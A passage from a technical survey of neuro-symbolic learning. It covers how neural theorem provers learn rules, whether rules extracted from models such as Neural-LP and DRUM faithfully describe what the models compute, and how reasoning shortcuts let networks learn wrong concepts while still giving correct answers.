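| 0.32 | `locatedIn(X,Y) :- neighborOf(X,Z), neighborOf(Z,W), locatedIn(W,Y)` |

A rule's confidence measures only how well the names fit its slots, so 0.63 does not mean "true 63% of the time". By the formula for match scores, a confidence of 0.32 means that at least one slot is at a distance of 1.14 from the predicate it is named after. The confidence is also an upper limit on the score of any proof that uses the rule.

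The user can read the best proof of a single answer and the approximate matches in it. In the example, the answer depends on treating `dadOf` as `fatherOf`, which a person can easily check. The vectors are as unreadable as any other network's parameters, so the proof doesn't show why those for the two names are 0.3 apart.

### The original comparison

Rocktäschel and Riedel compared their prover with ComplEx, a leading link prediction model at the time, on four small knowledge bases about countries, international relations, kinship and medical terms. They report that a version of the prover trained jointly with ComplEx, sharing its vectors, did better than ComplEx on three of the four. The plain prover was weaker. On kinship, it ranked the right fact above all altered versions 48% of the time, compared with 70% for ComplEx and 76% for the joint version. Rocktäschel and Riedel concluded that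 good vectors are hard to learn from proofs alone.

They also point out that the joint version recovered the rules needed for each of the three tasks on the countries data. Those tasks were built around known rules, but nobody has a list of correct rules for the other knowledge bases. In the kinship data, even the relation names are hidden, so rules look like `term15(X,Y) :- term5(Y,X)`.

### A test with planted rules

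In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, de Jong and Sha (2019) tested whether the prover learns true rules by planting a rule in generated data. One version of the data has 60 objects and five relations, and each relation holds for a given pair of objects with probability 0.25. The planted rule is that P0(x, y) holds whenever P1(x, y) and P2(x, y) both hold. The prover received three copies of the correct template, so it only had to find the right predicates for the slots.

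In the table below, recall is the share of planted rules that the prover recovered, averaged over 50 runs. ROC-AUC measures fact prediction as the chance that a true fact scores higher than a false one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns are for a modified training method.

| Planted rule | Recall, original | ROC-AUC, original | Recall, modified | ROC-AUC, modified |
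|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition on pairs | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Two conditions on pairs | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two conditions on single objects | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Three conditions on single objects | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

When the rule had two conditions on pairs, the original prover found it in about one run in fifty, yet still predicted facts well. De Jong and Sha suggest that it predicted facts by placing related predicates close together and matching them directly, without using any rule.

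A prover that had learned nothing about P2 and simply treated P0 as another name for P1 could have produced these scores. The planted rule implies every test fact, so P1 holds for all of them. Among pairs for which P0 is false, P1 holds one time in five. Such a prover would therefore score the true fact higher four times in five and tie the rest of the time, for a ROC-AUC of 0.90. The measured value was 0.89. For two conditions on single objects, where each predicate holds half the time, the same calculation gives 0.83, and the measured value was 0.81.

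### Why the wrong proof wins

De Jong and Sha trace the failure to how the prover scores proofs. A query gets the score of its best proof, and a proof gets the score of its weakest match, so each training example adjusts only the two vectors in the weakest match of the best proof.

They illustrate this with the rule that anyone who has a brother has a sibling. Given `hasBrother(emily)`, the prover can derive `hasSibling(emily)` in two ways. It can use a copy of the template, whose slots should move towards the two predicates, or it can match `hasSibling` with `hasBrother` directly. If the direct match scores higher with the random starting vectors, training moves the two predicates closer together, which raises its score further. The template's slots don't move, so the prover never learns the rule.

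The direct match gives the right answer for Emily, but the prover has learned the wrong relationship between "brother" and "sibling". The distance between them is the same in both directions, so the prover would also conclude that anyone who has a sibling has a brother. Even if it had scored well on its test facts, it would wrongly infer a brother for a person whose only sibling is a sister.

Several experiments support the diagnosis. At the end of training, the scores of the rule and the direct match had a correlation of −0.85, so where one succeeded the other usually hadn't. For the rule with two conditions on single objects, de Jong and Sha took the copy of the template that started closest to the planted rule and halved its distance from that rule, which raised recall from 0 to 0.90. Adding more copies to make a close start more likely helped much less. With 50 copies instead of 3, recall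 on two-condition rules reached only 0.06, and there were many more wrong rules to sort through.

The proposed remedy is to update more proofs during training. One change updates the two best proofs instead of one. Another updates the best proof of each kind, so that a proof through a rule is updated even if a direct match scores higher. For rules with two conditions on pairs, the first change alone raised recall to 0.16 and the second to 0.04, but together they raised it to 0.92. ROC-AUC for fact prediction rose only from 0.89 to 0.98, so it reveals little about whether the prover has learned the right rules.

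The modified prover still had an easy task, with five predicates, one planted rule and the correct template. Recall fell to 0.47 when de Jong and Sha planted two rules with two conditions each, and to 0.34 when a single rule had exceptions, as many rules in real data do, and held only 70% of the time.

### The cost of trying everything

Approximate matching also takes a lot of computation. Prolog stops pursuing a line of proof as soon as two names differ, but a neural theorem prover has to continue and score it. Rocktäschel and Riedel give the example of a rule with two conditions and a knowledge base of 1,000 facts. Any fact can match either condition, so the rule produces 1,000,000 proofs, and the prover learns from only one of them during training.

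Most facts match the goal poorly, so a prover can save time by skipping them. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, used a fast search for the facts whose vectors are nearest to the goal. This let them train on 112,581 facts from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. Accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 68.3% for an older link prediction model.

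The rules learned from WordNet show that a rule's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is true. The prover learned the sensible rule that X is a type of Y if Y has X as an instance, with confidence 0.996. It also learned, with confidence 0.998, that X has Y as a part if Y is similar to X, which does not follow.

De Jong and Sha found that a prover can skip facts and still keep more proofs. Their modified prover had a recall of 0.92 when it kept only the ten best-matching facts at each step, compared with 0.88 without a limit. Skipping facts can work as long as training still updates proofs of different kinds.

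### Generating a few rules for each goal

The original prover also tries every rule on every goal. Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, replaced the list of rules with a network that generates a few rules to suit the goal. They call the result a Conditional Theorem Prover. For a goal about grandparents, the network should produce a rule that chains two parent relations. In the simplest version, it computes the vector for each slot of the rule as

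f(x) = Wx + b

where x is the vector of the goal's predicate, and W and b are learned. On the knowledge base about international relations, this system needed two rules per goal, while the original prover went through sixty.

The rules are harder to inspect in this design because a network now generates them. To see a rule, a user has to choose a goal, run the network and decode its output. Minervini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a version that stores a list of rules and uses the goal to weight them. But the prover then applies a weighted average of the stored rules, which closely matches a rule on the list only when nearly all the weight falls on that rule.

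Conditional Theorem Provers and ordinary neural networks were tested on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. The systems were trained on puzzles with two to four links between relatives, then tested on puzzles with up to ten. Most ordinary networks got worse quickly as the number of links grew, although LSTMs did surprisingly well. Conditional Theorem Provers achieved the best results published until then, and many of their decoded rules are plainly right, such as the rule that a child's child is a grandchild.

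Other rules are less convincing, such as `neighOf(X,Y) :- neighOf(X,Z), locIn(Z,Y)`, which is listed for the countries data. Read literally, it implies that France is a neighbour of Europe, because France borders Belgium and Belgium is in Europe. The useful rule has "located in" on the left-hand side. The listed rule may be a misprint, or "neighbour of" may have been the nearest name, and a reader can't tell which from the rule alone.

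### Repairing the scores

*Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (Maene and De Raedt, 2023) proves that a neural theorem prover can give the same query different scores when the same knowledge is written in two equivalent ways.

The proof compares two programs that define a relation `eq`, which holds between each thing and itself. One program states this as a general rule, and the other lists the cases one by one. Suppose that grey matches both white and black with a score of 0.5, and that white and black match each other with a score of 0.25. With the general rule, the query `eq(white, black)` scores 0.25. With the list, the query can also match the fact `eq(grey, grey)`. White and black each match grey with a score of 0.5, so the query scores 0.5. As with Logic Tensor Networks, a user who rewrites a rule more neatly may change the answers.

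Their replacement, DeepSoftLog, treats a match score as the probability that two symbols match, and uses ProbLog for the rest. Equivalent programs then get equal scores, and training can update every proof, so a proof that scores highest early in training no longer has an advantage. The table compares four systems on the countries tasks. A system has to infer a country's region through the country's subregion in the first task, through its neighbours in the second, and through its neighbours' neighbours in the third. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, out of 100.

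| System | Through subregion | Through neighbours | Through neighbours' neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural theorem prover | 90.8 | 87.4 | 56.7 |
| Greedy version, which tries only the closest facts and rules | 100.0 | 90.8 | 87.7 |
| Conditional Theorem Prover | 100.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| DeepSoftLog | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 |

When Maene and De Raedt put the weakest-match and best-proof scoring back into DeepSoftLog, its score on the second task fell from 97.7 to 23.7. Without that scoring, DeepSoftLog faces the same hard counting problem as DeepProbLog. On large problems it has to approximate, and keeping only the best few proofs can bring back the problem that de Jong and Sha identified.

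Soft unification has another logical defect. If one name means the same as a second, and the second means the same as a third, then the first and third must also mean the same, but scoring each match separately doesn't enforce this. In *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs*, Maene and Tsamoura (2025) instead assign probabilities to complete groupings of the symbols by meaning, so the rule holds within each grouping. They report results up to 42% higher than those of earlier systems, which include all four in the table, according to their project page.

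### The line in 2025 and 2026

Cui, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, still describe neural theorem provers as hard to train, with poorly organised vectors. Like Rocktäschel and Riedel, they use link prediction to help. Replacing parts of the prover with link prediction operations made evaluation over 1,000 times faster on a large set of word relations, with a mild loss of accuracy. The prover is faster because it does less of the explicit proving that a user could have read.

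Some recent systems reason forwards from the facts instead of backwards from a query. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) points out that a neural theorem prover never computes the full set of facts that follow from its knowledge, so getting that set means querying the facts one at a time. *SoftReason* (2026) reasons forwards about images and improved on earlier methods for questions that need background knowledge. It keeps its facts as vectors throughout instead of converting them to definite symbols before reasoning, which gives it more information to learn from in training but leaves fewer readable intermediate steps.

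Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *AGEL-Comp*, use a neural theorem prover to check the plans of an agent based on a language model. They write that it gives a "provable guarantee" that a plan is valid under the agent's learned model of the world. That is a strong claim for a method in which any two names match to some degree, because a high score means only that all the matches in a proof were close. Whether the plan works also depends on the learned model.

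Other researchers keep the logic exact and use neural networks outside it. In *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026), a network ranks the options of an ordinary backward-chaining reasoner. Bad embeddings slow the search, but they can't make a false proof succeed. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) completely separates a language model from a symbolic reasoner, with no training signal between them.

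The term "neural theorem proving" now mostly refers to a different kind of system. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) uses it for language models that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Lean accepts or rejects each step exactly, with no soft unification.

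## Do rules extracted from a trained model describe what it computes?

Neural theorem provers and similar systems produce readable rules, but they make predictions using learned numbers, and converting those numbers into rules can change the predictions. The rules explain the model only if they lead to the same predictions.

### Sound, complete and faithful rules

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, define three terms for comparing a set of rules with a model. On every possible dataset, sound rules derive only facts that the model also predicts, complete rules derive every fact that the model predicts, and faithful rules do both.

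Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, give a medical example. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. Suppose the extracted rule is:

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- hasSymptom(X, Z), indicativeOf(Z, Y).
```

This rule is unsound because it derives both flu, which the model predicted, and tuberculosis, which the model didn't. A set of rules that derives neither disease is incomplete because it doesn't explain the flu prediction. The faithful rule also requires contact with someone who has the same disease.

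A weaker test measures how often the rules and the model agree on test data. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports that its 77 rules agreed with the model 90.7% of the time on Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations. An earlier method produced 318 rules that agreed 78.6% of the time. These results don't guarantee agreement on other data.

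### How Neural-LP and DRUM score a fact

A knowledge graph represents facts as labelled arrows between things. Neural-LP, a rule learner from 2017, predicts missing facts by following paths through such a graph. For example, `contact(alice, bob)` and `diagnose(bob, flu)` form a two-step path from Alice to flu. The relations along a path correspond to the conditions of a rule. Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) developed DRUM, a successor to Neural-LP.

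Both systems learn a weight for each relation at each step, and multiply these to get a weight for each rule. They store every relation as a matrix of ones and zeros, and multiplying the matrices counts the paths between two things. For DRUM, Wang and colleagues show that the score of a possible fact comes to

score(x, y) = Σ<sub>r</sub> w(r) × n(r, x, y)

where w(r) is the weight of rule r, and n(r, x, y) is the number of different ways in which its conditions match the data. Neural-LP adds up matches in much the same way. The model predicts the fact if the score exceeds a threshold β.

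A program extracts rules by going through the possible chains of relations and keeping those whose weight exceeds a second threshold, γ. The output looks like an ordinary logic program, in which a rule needs only one match and further matches change nothing. The model works differently because it adds up all the matches.

### A model that needs two flu contacts

Wang and colleagues describe a DRUM model in which the chain "contact, then diagnose" has weight 1, every other chain has weight 0, and the prediction threshold β is 1.5. If Alice has been in contact with one flu patient, the score is 1 and the model predicts nothing. With two such contacts, the score is 2 and the model predicts flu.

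No value of γ produces the right rule. If γ is 1 or more, the extraction returns no rules at all. If it is lower, the extraction returns

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y).
```

which derives flu from a single contact. Setting γ at least as high as β always makes the rules sound, because one match of any extracted rule is then enough to push the score past β. It doesn't make them complete.

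A better extraction method wouldn't solve the problem. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that for some Neural-LP models no set of ordinary rules is faithful, and Wang and colleagues proved the same for DRUM. "Ordinary" here means written in Datalog, a standard language for if-then rules. Applied to the flu model, the proof runs as follows:

1. Alice has two contacts with flu, Bob and Carol. The model predicts that she has flu, so a faithful set of rules must derive this. Assume that the rules don't mention Carol by name, since we can always pick a name that they don't use.
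2. Replace "Carol" with "Bob" throughout the data. Alice now has only one contact.
3. Every rule that applied before still applies, with Bob in Carol's place, because an ordinary rule can't require two variables to stand for different people.
4. The rules therefore derive flu from one contact, which the model does not. They are unsound, which contradicts the assumption that they were faithful.

### How many predictions the rules miss

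A model that is able to count might rarely do so. To check, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmarks from three knowledge graphs. They set γ equal to β, which gives the largest set of rules that is guaranteed to be sound, and measured the share of the model's predicted facts that the rules derived.

On the four benchmarks from Freebase, a database of general facts, the rules derived between 0.97% and 4.2% of the predictions with a threshold of 0.001, and between 0.09% and 0.21% with a threshold of 0.01. They did better on WordNet, typically deriving 5% to 30%. For DRUM, Wang and colleagues found that the rules derived less than 7% of the predictions on all 12 benchmarks at every threshold they tried.

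This is partly because rule weights are tiny. In a three-step Neural-LP model, each weight is a product of seven numbers, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5<sup>7</sup> is about 0.008. Few rules can exceed a threshold of 0.01 alone, so most predictions come from adding several weak matches together.

### Rules that people judge correct

Sadeghian and colleagues had earlier tested DRUM's rules on two computer science students, who read rules about family relationships, in order of weight, without knowing which system had produced them. The students marked the first rule in each list that seemed wrong. The table shows how many correct rules came before it.

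| Relation | Neural-LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

Sadeghian and colleagues explain that Neural-LP can't weight its longest rules independently. To learn that an uncle is a parent's brother or an aunt's husband, it gives weights of 0.5 to "brother" and "husband" at the first step and to "parent" and "aunt" at the second. Both correct rules then have weight 0.25, but so do "a parent's husband" and "an aunt's brother", either of which could be the father. DRUM avoids such mixtures by summing several sub-models, each with its own weights.

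The students compared the rules with what they knew about families, not with the model's predictions. DRUM's rules can therefore be true of families in general but explain few of the model's predictions.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to replace sums with maximums, so that a fact's score is the largest weight of any matching rule. Tena Cucala and colleagues call the result max-Neural-LP and prove that its extracted rules are faithful when γ equals β. On the Freebase benchmarks, its F1 scores ranged from 23.5 to 44.8, compared with 23.1 to 44.3 for the original. On two of the WordNet benchmarks, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 26.8% and from 46.0% to 17.0%. Both versions scored below the 50% expected from guessing on those two benchmarks.

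A second repair leaves the model alone and lets the rules count. Wang and colleagues add inequalities to the rule language, and the flu model becomes:

```
diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, V), contact(X, W), V ≠ W,
                  diagnose(V, Y), diagnose(W, Y).
```

Rules of this kind, with "or" allowed in the conditions, can provably represent any DRUM model faithfully. But the rules get long. If the model required ten flu contacts, the rule would have 20 conditions and 45 inequalities. Finding the rules is also slow, because the algorithm has to consider combinations of chains, and 200 relations allow 160,000 two-step chains. A faster version extracts one rule for each fact the model predicts on a particular dataset. It took less than three minutes per benchmark, but its rules may miss predictions the model makes on new data.

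The third option is to use a weaker model. Wang and colleagues propose two variants of DRUM. In SMDRUM, each sub-model uses only its best match, and the results are added up. Its rules can combine several chains, but extracting them all still takes exponential time. MMDRUM also keeps only the highest sub-model result, which makes extraction fast but limits each rule to a single chain. It can't learn, for example, that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over four benchmarks for each of the first three knowledge graphs. NELL consists of facts collected from the web.

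| Knowledge graph | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| WordNet | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

How much performance a model loses by having faithful rules depends on the data. MMDRUM's low average on NELL comes from one benchmark, where it scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. On the family data, the most restricted model did best.

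A rule can be faithful to the model and still be false. One of MMDRUM's top rules for families says that if X is Z's brother and Z is Y's brother, then X is Y's brother. X and Y can be the same person, so the rule implies that any man with a brother is his own brother. Because the rules are faithful, the model makes this mistake too. A user can find the error by reading the rule, without first seeing it in a prediction.

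*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) gives a method for testing whether a single proposed rule is sound for certain graph neural networks in which adding facts never lowers an output value.

### Newer models, similar losses

Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, present a system that learns rules with branches and loops as well as chains. During training, each condition in a rule is a weighted mixture of all the relations. To extract a readable rule, they keep the relations that make up the top quarter of the weight and join them with "or". One result was:

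```
niece(X, Y) :- niece(X, Z), (aunt(Y, X) or uncle(Y, X)), brother(Y, Z).
```

The last condition requires Y to be a brother, so the rule can't apply to aunts, even though they appear in it. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a compromise inside the model between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts.

They tried several extraction methods, and none worked best for every rule. With the method above, the share of queries with the right answer ranked first fell from 93.2% for the model to 68.4% for the extracted rules on family data, from 73.5% to 61.7% on Aboriginal Australian kinship terms, and from 87.8% to 71.2% on medical terms. A drop this large means the rules and the model often disagree. Equal scores wouldn't prove that they agree, though, since they could make different mistakes.

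The same problem arises in networks without relations or paths. A neural DNF model has a layer of units that behave roughly like "and", followed by a layer that behaves roughly like "or". *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) describes an "and" unit with five inputs and weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The usual extraction method drops small weights and treats the rest as equally important, so at best it returns a rule that requires all five conditions. But the unit is active whenever both conditions with large weights and at least two of the three with small weights hold, so it too counts conditions.

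Ordinary rules can express this count because the number of inputs is fixed. Baugh and colleagues split the unit into three rules, each leaving out one weak condition. This reduced the loss in F1 on nine of ten datasets, and on a dataset of mushrooms the loss fell from 31.6 points to 2.9. The time needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Some loss remains because the "or" units can respond to in-between values from the first layer, which the rules convert to true or false.

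### Extraction without loss

Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, avoid the loss by choosing different operators. In Gödel logic, "and" returns the smaller of two truth values, "or" returns the larger, and "not a" is 1 − a. With these operators, rounding before or after the calculation gives the same result, as long as no value is exactly 0.5. For example, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, "a and b" is 0.6, which rounds to true, and rounding a and b first also gives true. The product used in many Logic Tensor Networks gives 0.48, which rounds to false.

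Their network learns which conditions to include in a formula by giving exactly one option in each choice a weight above 0.5. Rounding the weights then produces a formula that matches the network's rounded output on every input. Training is harder because minimums and maximums can leave the network stuck on a poor formula, so they add random noise to help it escape.

On 12 tabular datasets, the average F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary neural network. An earlier rule-learning network scored 0.87, but its extracted rules scored 0.84. Most of the gap to the ordinary network comes from tasks with many classes, such as recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, where the score was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary network. The formulas also have no variables, so they can't express a general rule such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent".

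Bizzaro and Daniele also trained their system to tell whether X had won at noughts and crosses, using boards with handwritten digits in place of the symbols. In 4 of 30 runs, one version recovered the exact formula for a win. As in DeepProbLog, the formula explains only the logical part of the system.

### Which rules count as explanations?

The rules extracted from Max-Neural-LP, MMDRUM and the Gödel networks can be called explanations, because they give the same answers as the part of the model they describe. So can the rules from SMDRUM and from DRUM with counting rules, if the extraction finishes and the rules are short enough to read. The standard rules from Neural-LP and DRUM explain only the predictions they derive, and only when γ is at least as high as β.

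Rules extracted from GLIDR or decoded from neural theorem provers are better treated as new models derived from the original models. A user who needs to know exactly why a system gave an answer can run the extracted rules instead of the original model and accept lower accuracy.

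## Do the learned concepts mean what their names say?

Rules that match a model exactly can still mislead a reader, because the model can learn the wrong meaning for a concept such as "red light" and still give correct final answers. This problem, called a reasoning shortcut, can arise when the training data contain no labels for the concepts.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The car that must stop exactly when a red light or a pedestrian is visible could finish training with its two concepts swapped. The output named "red light" would respond to pedestrians, and the output named "pedestrian" would respond to red lights. The car would still stop for both and drive on when it detects neither. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so swapping them doesn't change the answer or raise the training loss.

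MNIST addition has the same problem if the training set is small. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which every training pair is either a 4 and a 5 with the label 9 or a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A network could fit this data by classifying every digit correctly, but it could also classify every 2 as a 4, every 3 as a 1, every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6. The sums would still be right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments of digits to images fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

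### Why accurate answers don't settle the concepts

If the rules send two different combinations of concepts to the same answer, perfect accuracy on the answers doesn't determine the concepts. This holds even if the rules are correct and the data are unlimited and free of errors. Marconato and colleagues prove it by constructing a second network that is just as accurate as the right one:

1. Let f* be a network that extracts the right concepts and β the inference layer, so that the answer for an image x is β(f*(x)).
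2. By assumption, two different combinations c and c′ lead to the same answer, so β(c) = β(c′). For example, c could be "pedestrian but no red light" and c′ "red light but no pedestrian".
3. Let f be a network that outputs c′ wherever f* outputs c, and otherwise agrees with f*.
4. Then β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every image. The training examples consist only of images and answers, so no number of them can favour f* over f.

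The choice of neuro-symbolic method makes little difference. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss all treat a rule in the same way when the concepts are certain, so a shortcut that assigns definite concepts works equally well in all of them. The number of these shortcuts is

Σ<sub>α</sub> 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

Here g is a combination of true concepts, and α is an assignment of concepts that the network could learn. The bracket equals 1 if the assignment always leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the correct assignment. In the driving example, three of the four combinations of "red light" and "pedestrian" mean "stop". The network can map each of these three to any of the three and still answer correctly, which gives 3³ = 27 assignments, 26 of them wrong.

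The formula depends on four things, which are also the four causes of shortcuts:

- **The rules.** Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1. The rule 2A + B gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so it allows no shortcuts. The rule "A or B" gives the same answer for three of them.
- **The training data.** Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the two sums above removes all 59 shortcuts. The first example fixes the 5, which then fixes the 4 and the 3, and the 3 fixes the 2.
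- **The loss.** A loss based only on final answers doesn't penalise wrong concepts. Extra terms in the loss can.
- **The network.** Suppose the task is to tell whether two images show different bits. A network that processes both images together can learn 15 shortcuts. If one network processes each image separately, only one is left, which exchanges 0 and 1.

The network's design also makes the full version of MNIST addition safe, even though many pairs of digits share a sum. To exploit 4 + 5 = 3 + 6, a network would have to classify a 4 as a 3 when it appears next to a 5, but as a 4 elsewhere. A network that sees one image at a time can't do this, and the sums of pairs of equal digits then determine every digit. The guarantee is weaker when the sums are only nearly perfect. For two images, the bound on the concept error shrinks with the square root of the error in the sums, so a small error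 in the sums can accompany a much larger one in the digits.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the road

When a pedestrian steps into the road, the car with the swapped concepts stops and gives a red light as the reason. This explanation is faithful to the model's computation, because the output named "red light" did cause the car to stop, but it is false because there is no red light. A user who checked only whether the car stopped would not notice the error.

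Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if users only need accurate answers that comply with the rules. They matter once someone relies on the concepts themselves. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but if the concept is wrong, the proof doesn't guarantee that the car stops for pedestrians. Wrong concepts can also keep later rule changes from working as intended, such as a change that lets ambulances pass red lights.

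### How many shortcuts do common tasks allow?

Researchers can count a task's possible shortcuts before training. A tool in rsbench, a suite of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts, turns the formula above into a logical formula and estimates the number of its solutions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) instead uses an answer set program to search for alternative assignments. It covers eight tasks from rsbench and stops counting at 10,000. The last column counts only assignments that use every concept exactly once.

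| Task | Type | Possible shortcuts | With each concept used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | Arithmetic | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | Arithmetic | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | Arithmetic | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Arithmetic | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | Visual logic | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | Visual logic | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | Driving | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | Driving | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

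The figures for visual logic and driving come from two to eight made-up examples per task, and a full training set would rule out some of these shortcuts. The figures also count what a network could learn rather than what trained networks do learn.

Checking only for swaps can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues describe three outputs that should be 0, 1 and 2, with rules that each output is one more than the one before, counting 2 + 1 as 0. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the wrong assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy all of them. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case, but the search took about half a second even for the driving tasks, which have 21 outputs.

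When the search finds shortcuts, a second program removes them by setting the right concept for one output at a time. MNIST-EvenOdd needed two such steps. BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images, needed 21, so someone had to specify the concept for every output.

### What trained systems learn

Trained systems do take the shortcuts that their tasks allow. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepProbLog on three tasks, giving it the correct rules for each and measuring F1 scores for answers and concepts. On ordinary MNIST addition, which has no shortcuts for this design, it scored 98% for the sums and 99% for the digits. When it only had to tell whether the sum was odd or even, it scored 99% for the answers but 43% for the digits. On a task about pictures of geometric objects, it scored 99% for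 the answers and 25% for the concepts.

The odd-or-even task has an especially simple shortcut. A network can reduce the ten digit concepts to two, classifying every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and still correctly predict whether the sum is odd or even.

Many systems learn the rules as well as the concepts. This gives them more ways to be wrong, because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues tested five such systems on the odd-or-even task, without concept labels. The learned concepts have no names here, so they first matched the concepts to the digits they fitted best. They scored the learned rule by giving it the correct digits and checking its answers.

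| System | Rule | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 99% | 43% | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | Learned | 90% | 9% | 54% |
| Self-explaining network with reconstruction | Learned | 99% | 49% | 53% |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 94% | 7% | 52% |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, probabilistic version | Learned | 99% | 7% | 50% |
| Ensemble of concept extractors | Learned | 99% | 30% | 36% |

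Learning the rules usually made the concepts worse on this task. Four of the five systems that learned them had worse concepts than DeepProbLog, which was given the rules, and none learned a rule that did much better than guessing when given the correct digits. On the geometric objects, learning the rules made little difference because the concepts were already poor when the rules were given. DeepProbLog scored 25%, and two systems that learned the rules scored 19% and 22%.

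Another experiment left out all training pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. A system can then replace each digit with 0 or 1 as before and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer on every training pair, but −1 on the missing ones. A concept bottleneck model scored 99% on familiar kinds of pair and 1% on the missing kind. Labels for all the concepts raised the score on the missing kind only to 40%, because the model could still learn the wrong rule from the right digits. With additional training on the correct rule, that score reached 97%.

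### Ruling shortcuts out

The table compares remedies on the example with two sums. It gives the number of assignments that still fit when training uses additional information, assuming that one network classifies each image separately and treats all images of a digit alike.

| Added to the two sums | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A penalty for failing to reconstruct the images | 36 |
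| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The product of the digits | 4 |
| The product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| One labelled 4 and one labelled 3 | 1 |

Reconstruction helps when a network gives two digits the same name. For example, classifying both 2 and 5 as 4 can fit the sums, but a decoder that receives only "4" doesn't have enough information to draw the right digit. Reconstruction doesn't prevent the shortcut that turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 4, 1, 3 and 6, because each digit still gets a different name and the decoder can learn to reverse the mapping. Reconstruction is also hard for dashcam images, where a pedestrian is a small part of a complicated scene. When Bortolotti and colleagues added reconstruction to a concept bottleneck model on the odd-or-even task, neither the concepts nor the rules improved.

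Training on several tasks at once works only if the tasks complement each other. Exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product, although Marconato and colleagues write that these two tasks together leave only the correct assignment. Removing these swaps requires a comparison of the two digits. In real applications, it is often unclear which second task would remove the remaining shortcuts, and someone has to collect the labels for it.

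Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the worst case, though, it requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. Processing each object separately reduces the number of labels needed, because what the network learns from a labelled 3 then applies wherever a 3 appears.

Renaming the concepts after training is sometimes enough. If a network has consistently swapped 4 and 8, the user can detect this with a few labelled images and switch the names back. Renaming doesn't work when several concepts have been merged, because the network no longer distinguishes between them.

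### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get by with very few labels by using prototypes. Theirs serve only to classify images, unlike the prototypes that Hinnerichs and colleagues use to generate them. A network turns each image into a code z, and the prototype m<sub>c</sub> of a concept c is the average code of its labelled examples. The probability of the concept then depends on the distance to each prototype:

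p(c | x) = e<sup>−‖z − m<sub>c</sub>‖²</sup> / Σ<sub>c′</sub> e<sup>−‖z − m<sub>c′</sub>‖²</sup>

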